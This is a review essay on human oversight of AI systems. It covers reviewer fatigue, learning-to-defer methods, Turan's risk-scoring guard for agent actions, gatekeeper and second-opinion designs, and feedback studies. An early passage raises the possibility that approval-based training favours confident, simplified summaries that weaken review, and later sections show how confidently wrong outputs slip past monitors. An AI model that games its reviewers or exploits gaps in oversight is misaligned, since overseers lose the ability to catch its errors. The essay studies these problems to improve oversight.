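In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished. That person has to approve actions, check results and foresee side effects while the agent produces plans and messages faster than anyone can read them. The paper cites evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

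Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because a plant's control system didn't adapt to the operator's inattention. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, and such summaries make the next review weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Much of their evidence that oversight erodes people's abilities comes from other kinds of AI use or from self-reports.

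They propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions together for one review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | The reviewer regularly does the task without AI |
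| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output |

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine these measures, partly because breaks and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing. They concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers about the planted errors could reduce that risk, but they might then look for those kinds of error and miss others.

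### Bad designs or review itself

Mitchell and colleagues blame current designs, and their remedies assume that better ones would work. The same argument is the main reply to the critics as a group. Many of the failures the critics describe involve people with too little time, too little practice or a reason to approve. Design clearly makes some difference. In the air traffic experiment, students recovered faster when the software highlighted possible conflicts than when it resolved them.

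But remedies can fail too. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make a problem worse and applies it to training, procedures and design. The explanation that review failed because of poor design also risks becoming impossible to refute. Someone can always imagine a better design after a failure, so defenders of review need to specify the design before the test.

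A useful trial would randomly assign similar cases to the AI alone, the AI with routine sign-off, or the AI with the redesigned review. Independent experts would establish the right answers so researchers could measure the errors reviewers fixed and the ones they introduced. The trial should run for months, since complacency may take time to develop. If the redesigned review produced fewer errors than the AI alone throughout, that would suggest the earlier failures were due to poor design. If several well-resourced designs lost their advantage as reviewers got used to a reliable system, that would be good evidence against review itself, at least for that kind of work.

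Such a trial takes a lot of reviewing time when errors are rare. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers fix about 60% of its errors. Estimating that 60% to within ten percentage points requires about 92 errors, or about 9,200 reviewed outputs. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 3,000 hours of reviewing for one design. Planting errors would reduce the hours needed, but the more frequent errors might keep reviewers more alert than in normal work. Researchers could plant errors at several rates to see whether reviewers catch a smaller share as errors become rarer.

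## The case for sending people only selected decisions

Many of the failures in the previous section involve a reviewer who sees too many outputs, nearly all of them correct. A third view is that human attention is limited, so organisations should reserve it for decisions where a person is more likely than the machine to be right. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this view to the supervision of AI agents. One person can't follow many agents that run continuously, so supervisors have to choose which ones to examine, and they need explicit rules for when an agent must stop and ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that routine work should go ahead without review if it stays within preset limits.

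The reviewer in the earlier example fixes 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewing them all leaves 48.5 errors. Suppose software could sort the same outputs into a group of 800 with 10 errors and a group of 200 with 40. Reviewing only the 200 would remove 24 errors and add 4.8, leaving 30.8 in total. Reviewing the other 800 as well would remove six more errors but add 23.7. The reviewer would do a fifth of the work and leave fewer errors, provided the sorting is accurate and the reviewer does as well on the difficult group as on the easy one.

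### The deferral rule

Suppose Nevada let its tool issue some rulings without a referee, which its current plan doesn't allow. For each appeal, let *a* be the chance that the AI would rule wrongly, *p* the chance that the referee would, and *c* the cost of the referee's time. The expected loss is *a* if the AI decides and *p* + *c* if the referee does. The system should therefore hand the case to the referee, which researchers call deferral, when

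***a* > *p* + *c*.**

The time referees spend on a question has to be measured in the same units as errors. If the agency would accept one more wrong ruling to save ten hours of referees' time, then half an hour is equivalent to 0.05 of a wrong ruling, or a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of one. The appeals below are invented.

| Appeal | AI's chance of error | Referee's chance of error | Referee's error plus cost | Who decides |
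|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline, clear dates | 2% | 3% | 8% | AI |
| Witnesses disagree about a dismissal | 30% | 12% | 17% | Referee |
| One document missing | 9% | 6% | 11% | AI |
| Unsettled point of law | 40% | 38% | 43% | AI |

In the case with the missing document, the referee would do better than the AI, but not by enough to justify the half hour it would take. In the case with the unsettled point of law, the AI is very unsure, but the referee would hardly do better, so asking the referee gains little. The rule leaves out accountability, and an agency might still want a person to settle new points of law for that reason.

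An office with a fixed number of hours can rank cases by how much a person would reduce the expected error per minute of review, then work down the list until time runs out. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) describes the general version, in which a manager divides limited human effort among cases and gives some of them none. Both approaches require an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong on each case, not just its average error rate.

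Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second gave better warning of its mistakes.

### Learning to defer

Since the 1950s, researchers have built classifiers that can decline to answer, usually with a fixed penalty for each refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a person still has to decide the declined cases and will be better at some than at others. In their hypothetical example, software is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. They called their method "learning to defer" and showed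 that it reduces to the fixed-penalty approach when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

The system learns from past cases for which its designers know both the right answer and what the person decided. Training minimises a loss function, a number that measures how badly the AI and the person do together. With a cost for asking, the loss is the average over all cases of

**(1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × (*P* + *c*).**

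*r* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the AI decides. *A* is 1 if the AI's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *P* is defined the same way for the person's answer. The loss counts only the AI's mistake when the AI decides, and the person's mistake plus the penalty for asking when the system defers. Over many cases of one kind, *A* averages *a* and *P* averages *p*, so the average loss is lowest when the system follows the deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this for the version with no penalty for asking in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

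Software can't easily minimise this loss directly, because a small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions and so gives no sign of whether it helped. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. Their model divides 100% among the possible answers and one extra option, which is to ask the person. The substitute loss for each training case is

**−log(share on the right answer) − *R* × log(share on asking),**

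where *R* is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Every case trains the model to put more weight on the right answer, and the cases that the person got right also train it to put more weight on asking. Suppose the likeliest answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance. The loss is lowest when that answer gets 39% (0.7 ÷ 1.8) and asking gets 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). Asking has the larger share, so the system defers.

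A simpler approach is to train the AI by itself, then decide who handles each case by comparing estimates of how often the AI and the person are right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the AI's limited capacity. In their example, the person is always right about a large group of complicated cases, and a simple model trained on all the cases fits neither that group nor the smaller one well. If designers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model can leave the large group to the person and learn the smaller one properly.

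The standard method assumes that a person's accuracy depends on the case but not on how many cases they have already handled, so their 200th decision of the day would be as good as their first. The method can include a penalty for using the person's time, but it can't represent their attention running out.

### A reviewer who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped the assumption that a person's accuracy is constant. Their system, FALCON, decides whether to defer to the person based on the case and the person's cumulative workload, which is the number of cases it has deferred to them so far in the session.

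The workload determines how accurate the person is. Accuracy first rises to a peak as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a base level. After *n* cases, once the peak has passed, it is

**base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *m*))),**

where *m* marks the middle of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. In one test, each session had 200 pictures to classify. The person's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and declined towards a base between 40% and 50%. The AI alone was right about 65% of the time, so the person began the session better than the AI but could end it worse.

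Under these conditions, asking about one case affects the person's accuracy on every later case. A question about an easy picture early in the session may leave the person less reliable on a hard one an hour later, so the decision to ask has to take that loss into account. FALCON learns a policy by trial and error over whole simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct decision. Its designers also set upper and lower limits on the person's share of the cases. If the policy sends the person too many cases during training, the penalty for sending them grows until the share is back within the limits, and the reverse happens if it sends too few. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, give the person about 60% of the cases.

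FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points on four image collections, averaged over every division of the work from all-human to all-AI. Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from dividing the work when the person stayed accurate throughout the session.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the human performance in these experiments by generating answers from fatigue curves, even in a test based on the measured decline in mammogram readers' performance. The simulated person was equally likely to misjudge an easy image and a hard one, and every case added the same amount of fatigue. The results show that a system designed to account for fatigue does better when the person tires as assumed, but not that a real workplace would gain as much.

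### Experts who change over time

A person's accuracy can fall and then recover. For example, a radiologist may get worse during the morning and improve after lunch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) keeps the deferral rule but lets the person's chance of error vary with time, without assuming a particular curve. One version of the system learns a separate rule for each point in a session. Another carries information from one case to the next, including whether the person got the last deferred case right.

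Mou and colleagues first simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real image annotators. Their two versions beat the standard method by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. They then replayed the annotators' actual answers in the original order, and the version that carries information forward gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. There were only 200 answers from each person, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

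The replay is better evidence than a simulation because it uses the annotators' real mistakes, which depend on the image. But the annotators labelled every image in their sessions, so the replay can't show whether they would have stayed accurate for longer if a system had sent them fewer images, which is the main benefit supporters of selective review expect.

Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern over a session. Without information about recent mistakes, the system lost at most 0.36 points, though that information mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Because this information comes only from deferred cases, a system that has nearly stopped deferring to a tired person can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

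### When more escalation is less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI agents that run commands and edit files. Software called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold increases the escalation rate, the share of actions sent for review. Fewer dangerous actions then bypass the reviewer, but the reviewer is more tired when checking the ones that are sent.

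In Turan's model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers their chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, including ten evenly spread dangerous ones, and the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. By the 65th, they catch only one dangerous action in five. Over all 100 reviews, their average chance of missing a dangerous action is about 44%, so about 4.4 of the ten get through.

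Now suppose the guard sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. The reviewer's average chance of missing a dangerous action falls to 6%, so about 0.5 of the eight get through. Adding the two that the guard never sent brings the total to about 2.5.

The advantage depends on how well the guard chooses. If it picked 40 actions at random, they would include four of the ten dangerous ones on average, and about 6.2 would get through. The guard's 40 would have to include at least six of the ten to do better than full review. By the same formula, the advantage also disappears if the reviewer can handle enough actions before tiring.

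| Reviews before reliability falls | Dangerous actions let through, all 100 reviewed | Dangerous actions let through, 40 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.0 |

The order of the reviews also matters. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 took the guard's 40 actions first and then the other 60, only about 1.9 dangerous actions would get through, fewer than if they stopped after 40. The model doesn't count safe actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, so extra reviews do harm only when they come before a dangerous action. An agent mid-task often can't wait for its actions to be sorted by risk, but a benefits office could sort its appeals this way.

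Turan's own calculations used 125 actions that he labelled by hand. He chose many of them because they were hard to judge, and two-thirds needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy sent 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. At the three capacities he tried, the best policy still sent the reviewer most of the actions, between 64% and 72%.

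Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. If each extra review makes the next one worse, and the guard is reasonably good at choosing which decisions to send, more reviews will do harm beyond some point. Whether a real office has reached that point depends on how quickly its reviewers tire. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends targeted review, but it calls the saving in attention a design claim because it measured neither reviewers' time nor the defects they miss.

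### Objections to selective review

An AI that is confidently wrong won't defer, so no one sees the mistake. In the example above, two dangerous actions never reached the reviewer, so even a more careful reviewer wouldn't have caught them. Turan's guard caught every dangerous action only when it also sent nearly every safe one for review. An office that checks only deferred cases won't find these mistakes, so it also needs to check a random sample of the decisions the AI made alone.

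Making the guard more cautious produces more false warnings. As with overload alarms, most warnings will be false if the danger is rare, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the warnings can overwhelm the reviewer. A guard that flags 1% of 10,000 harmless actions sends 100 of them for review. If the guard supplies only a risk score, the reviewer has to either investigate the action from the beginning or trust the score.

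Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. Turan instructed a language model to judge the 125 actions as three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real people might agree more or less than these personas. But without an agreed right answer, designers can't properly train a system to defer, and the threshold they choose partly reflects one person's tolerance for risk. Turan limits his argument to judgements of this kind. When the right answer becomes known later, as with bank fraud, an organisation can measure whether the person or the AI was right more often.

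Perhaps the most important objection concerning overload is that the selected cases are harder, so reviewing fewer of them may not reduce strain. Twelve ordinary appeals at 20 minutes each take a referee four hours, but seven difficult ones at 40 minutes each take four hours and 40 minutes. The referee also loses the rest that easy cases provided. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FALCON ignores differences in how tiring cases are, and Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may depend on difficulty.

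Harder cases can also reduce the gain in accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, reviewing the 200 riskiest outputs left 30.8 errors. If the reviewer fixed only 30% of the errors in that group and spoiled 6% of the correct outputs, 47.6 errors would remain, only slightly fewer than the 50 with no review. People may not realise they are doing badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

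### AI as first filter or second opinion

Clinics can divide cases between an AI and a specialist in two ways. The AI can act as a gatekeeper, examining every patient and sending only those it flags to the specialist. Clinics use the AI device IDx-DR this way to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. The AI can also give a second opinion after the specialist has examined the patient.

A hypothetical example shows the drawbacks of each arrangement. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have a disease. The AI detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, while the specialist detects 80% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy people. Their mistakes are independent. In the second-opinion arrangement, a patient is diagnosed if either the AI or the specialist gives a positive result.

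| Arrangement | Patients the specialist sees | Cases found, out of 20 | Healthy people diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 1,000 | 16 | 49 |
| AI as first filter | 116 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| AI as second opinion | 1,000 | 19.6 | 142 |

Only the filter reduces the specialist's workload. A second opinion finds more cases, but it adds a step to every consultation and leads to many more false diagnoses.

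*Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) presents a model in which the first opinion influences, or "anchors", the final diagnosis. In the example, if a correct flag from the AI raised the specialist's detection rate from 80% to 90%, the filter would find 16.2 cases, slightly more than the specialist alone. Dai and Singh conclude that a filter doesn't necessarily increase missed diagnoses, although an incorrect flag can lead the specialist to diagnose a healthy patient.

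In their model, the filter works best for low-risk patients and the second opinion works best for high-risk patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most. For some patients in between, the best option in the model is to use no AI at all, because the harm from anchoring can outweigh the value of the extra information. This happens even though doctors are least certain about these patients, which ought to make another opinion especially useful.

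Dai and Singh also applied the model to data on glaucoma patients. When specialists missed many cases and a missed diagnosis was costly, a highly sensitive AI used as a second opinion cut expected costs by about 38% to 68% compared with no AI. When a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment cost the same, the filter cut them by about 25% to 45%. If specialists already detected most cases, using AI for everyone could make results worse. These figures were calculated from a model, and screening trials are needed to measure how either arrangement affects patients.

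Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, extend this advice to other kinds of work. They would let AI act alone on simple, low-risk tasks and have it challenge people's decisions on complex, high-risk ones. But they use "risk" to mean the harm an error could cause, while in Dai and Singh's model it mainly means the patient's chance of having the disease. A bank transfer of a moderate sum can still be easy to judge, so the result for intermediate-risk patients is no reason to avoid using AI for it.

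## Do people correct wrong AI advice, and does feedback teach them to?

Selective review sends people the cases on which an AI is most likely to be wrong. This can reduce errors only if those people recognise wrong advice. In most experiments, they don't do this well enough to beat the AI. But few of those experiments told people afterwards whether they or the AI had been right, so the results may reflect how untrained reviewers perform more than what reviewers can learn.

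### Who is better at the task

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.23), but results differed greatly between kinds of task and between strong and weak AI systems.

| Results included | Pair compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
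|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as possible diagnoses. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, too few to establish that working together helped there. Accepting or rejecting an AI's output is a decision, so the negative figure for decision tasks is the relevant one for human review.

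In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more than the kind of task. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits Bainbridge's objection that someone who decides less well than a computer is poorly placed to check it. It also means that people were best at correcting the AI on tasks where an organisation had the least reason to use it.

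Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the newer analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone. That doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because people also become more accurate when they accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. The researchers tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

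### Feedback across the same studies

Berger and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed because people had no way to learn which ones to believe. They split the 370 results into 98 in which participants received outcome feedback, nearly always after every trial, and 272 in which they didn't. The table gives their estimates on the same scale as before, with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model.

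| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. Studies with both explanations and feedback had the best estimate, though its interval includes zero. The difference between these two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Starting from even odds that feedback makes a difference, the probability after seeing the results is 95% for studies with explanations, 37% for studies without them, and 70% for all studies together.

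Feedback and explanations might work together because feedback can teach people what to look for in an explanation. Suppose the Nevada tool explains each draft ruling by listing the documents it relied on. A referee who never learns which rulings were wrong may find a long list reassuring, but one who does learn might notice that the bad rulings tend to leave out the employer's letter, and start looking for it.

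But none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and not to others, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The result was −0.54 when the AI was better at the task than people and 0.46 when people were better, a difference of a full point. If people were better in 60% of the results with explanations and feedback, and in none of those with explanations alone, that would produce the whole difference of 0.60 even if feedback had no effect. A smaller imbalance would produce part of it.

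Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding to their model, one at a time, each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the result did not change. Factors nobody recorded could still explain it. For instance, researchers may be more likely to provide feedback when they have picked a task that people can learn. The estimate for the best-performing combination also comes from only 24 results in at most five papers.

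Most of the feedback studies reported only average performance, which mixes people's first attempts with their last. In the three studies Berger and colleagues found with data on individual trials, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time only if they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning, although following a good AI more often is a different skill from catching its mistakes.

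None of the 370 results came from routine work or from people handling more than one task at once, so the results can't show whether a busy reviewer would have the attention to learn from feedback.

### Physicians who saw what happened to their patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a drug not yet proved effective. An AI had labelled each of 60 patients as highly or less sensitive to the drug. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to treat, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

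In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the labels were useless for deciding whom to treat. The physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

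The outcomes they saw partly explain the mistake. The next table works out what a physician with average treatment rates would have seen.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Patients treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recovery rate if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate if untreated | 20% | 20% |
| Patients who recovered | 19.4 (65%) | 14.4 (48%) |

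More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, as the AI had predicted, but only because the physicians gave more of them the drug. To discover that the label was wrong, a physician had to ignore the totals and compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups. Even an exact count might not have revealed the error, because with about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. But chance would favour either group equally often, so it can't explain why the physicians as a whole tended to agree with the label.

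The physicians' errors are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The correct rating was zero. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which is enough to rule out a strong effect. But about 24 of the 34 or 35 treated patients also recovered, and someone who mainly remembers those recoveries will think the drug works.

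In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. Vinas and colleagues think treating fewer of these patients led to the lower ratings, although physicians who believed in the drug may simply have used it more. They also suggest automation bias as a cause. In the first experiment, physicians' stated attitudes to AI didn't predict how far they followed the labels.

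These findings don't contradict the reanalysis, because the physicians received a different kind of feedback. They saw the outcome of their own choice, but never learned what would have happened if they had chosen differently, or whether the label was correct. They knew nothing about a patient except the label, so they couldn't form their own view to compare with it. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and it wasn't unreasonable to assume that it had.

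The experiments also had no group that made the same decisions without seeing outcomes, so feedback may have weakened the physicians' trust somewhat without removing it. But the results show that giving professionals relevant outcome data isn't enough for them to discover an AI's error, at least over 60 invented patients in a single session.

### Explanations for people who can and can't judge the case

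Physicians did much better in a study where they could examine the evidence themselves. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, summarises the experiment, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language.

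Explanations from a large language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would help overall only if the AI was right in more than about 62% of cases. A test with a very accurate AI would therefore show an overall benefit, even though the explanations made people more likely to misdiagnose cases the AI got wrong.

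The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. This would explain the difference, but experienced physicians and laypeople differ in many other ways, and researchers can't randomly assign medical experience.

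Experience didn't fully protect people from deferring to AI. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, and the effect was especially strong when an explanation came first. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

Physicians probably trusted the AI more in the drug experiments than in the dermatology study because a label on an invented patient gave them no independent basis for doubting it, whereas they could judge a skin lesion for themselves. The two studies used different tasks and different physicians, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

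### What one scientist caught

AI agents can make more kinds of mistakes than a single recommendation can contain. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied who caught such mistakes during three sessions at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran the instrument, analysed the images and chose where on the sample to measure next. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to several specialist agents. Afterwards, language models reviewed the complete message logs to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error.

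| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| First caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| First caught by the lead agent | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| First caught by a specialist agent | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |

The scientist caught fewer errors than the agents, but some were errors the agents had already missed. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent found the fault in the code. The scientist also spotted that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the software had reported orientations where the data had no valid peak. The agents mostly found problems by reading code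 and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense.

The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors attributed to the scientist in the logs, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

These percentages aren't the reviewer's catch rate, *d*, because the logs leave out errors that the scientist and all the agents missed, and include errors that an agent dealt with before the scientist had a chance to catch them. Depending on the session, 32% to 41% of the corrections changed only a mistaken belief and required no fix.

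The scientist corrected 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The scientist may have learned from feedback, since they saw the results of the team's work within minutes and could ask what had gone wrong. But the work also changed, from mostly setting up the system in the first session to more scientific analysis in the third, which the scientist was well placed to judge. Luthra and colleagues studied one scientist and one set of agents, and the counts depend on the models' labels. A human annotator who checked 21 of the correction histories agreed with 18.

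### When feedback can teach

These studies suggest four conditions for learning to correct an AI. No study tested all four, so the conditions are inferences from where people did well and badly.

Feedback has to arrive while the person still remembers the case. A referee who hears within the hour that a draft cited a repealed law can recall the draft and why it seemed acceptable. If a court reverses the ruling eight months later, the referee may remember only the result.

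The person also has to be able to trace a bad outcome to the AI's mistake. If an AI calls a mole harmless and a pathologist reports a melanoma, the doctor knows the AI was wrong. A treated patient's failure to recover is much weaker evidence, because 30% of treated patients in the physicians' experiments failed to recover under either label. The physicians could learn almost nothing from a single case, and comparing groups of cases required careful counting.

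Feedback that depends on earlier decisions can also mislead people, because they may learn only about the AI errors they already suspected. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues compared cardiologists' readings of heart scans with an AI's for 854 patients in the AI group of a randomised trial. The AI rejected about a quarter of the scans for poor image quality. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed on 512 patients, 474 of whom they cleared, and disagreed on 113. In a separate survey, 61 cardiologists said that when an AI contradicted them they would usually order more tests, review the data again or ask a colleague. These steps would often reveal who was right. But if only disagreements lead to extra tests, the cardiologists won't discover any disease among the 474 patients whom they and the AI both cleared.

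An AI's errors have to be frequent enough for people to learn from them. In a typical 30-trial experiment, an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time makes seven or eight mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that it makes none. A referee who reviews 3,000 drafts a year from such a system would see 30 wrong ones, and if courts corrected a tenth of those, the referee would learn of three errors a year. An employer could provide more feedback by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed as a way to monitor reviewers. Because the employer already knows the right answer, it could tell the referee immediately.

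Finally, the person needs some way to judge the case without the AI. Otherwise, feedback can teach them only how reliable the AI is on average. If someone is right 55% of the time and learns that the AI is right 73% of the time, the best they can do with that knowledge is accept all its advice, which makes them as accurate as the AI. To do better, they have to learn which cases it gets wrong, and that requires something that differs between good and bad advice, such as a feature of the case, a flaw in the explanation or a conflict with their own answer.

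This limits what outcome feedback can do for human review. Feedback could fairly quickly stop people from habitually rejecting good advice, because the AI's average accuracy is easy to learn. Teaching people to spot particular errors should take longer and may be impossible in jobs where the reviewer sees only what the AI provides.

### A trial of feedback

A trial could settle most of this by giving everyone the same AI and the same cases while randomly varying the feedback they get. One group would get no feedback, another would see only the outcome of their own decisions, as the physicians did, and a third would see the correct answers. Half of each group would also get the AI's explanations. Comparing the resulting six groups would test whether the kind of feedback explains the conflicting results and whether explanations work only when people can check them.

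People might improve because they got better at the task, not because they learned anything about the AI, so the trial would also need groups who did the task without AI, with and without feedback. Every participant should return some weeks after training for new cases without feedback, so that researchers could see what they had retained.

Suppose this final test includes 20 cases on which the AI is wrong, and people's true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point improvement in the catch rate between two groups would take about 55 people in each. Detecting that explanations change the effect of feedback by ten points would take about 110 in each, or 660 for the six main groups. That would be a large study of professionals, but the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues recruited a third of that number.

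The researchers would have to report separately how often people corrected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. If both rose, people might have become more suspicious of the AI without getting better at recognising its errors.

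## Do forced first judgements and varied AI advice reduce wrong decisions?

Reviewers can learn from outcome feedback only after someone has found the right answer. Cognitive forcing acts earlier, by making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. Varied advice changes the kind of help from case to case, for example by hiding the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Both could improve decisions even in an office that rarely learns which of its decisions were wrong. Cognitive forcing has had mixed results so far. Software that learns which kind of advice to show and when has done better, but mostly in online experiments.

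### Ways to make people think first

In the strictest design, people record their own answer, then see the AI's and decide whether to change theirs. A milder design delays the AI's answer, which gives people time to study the case but doesn't require them to do so. Another hides the advice until the person asks for it. Some newer designs show the AI's output immediately but require people to answer questions about it before they can accept it.

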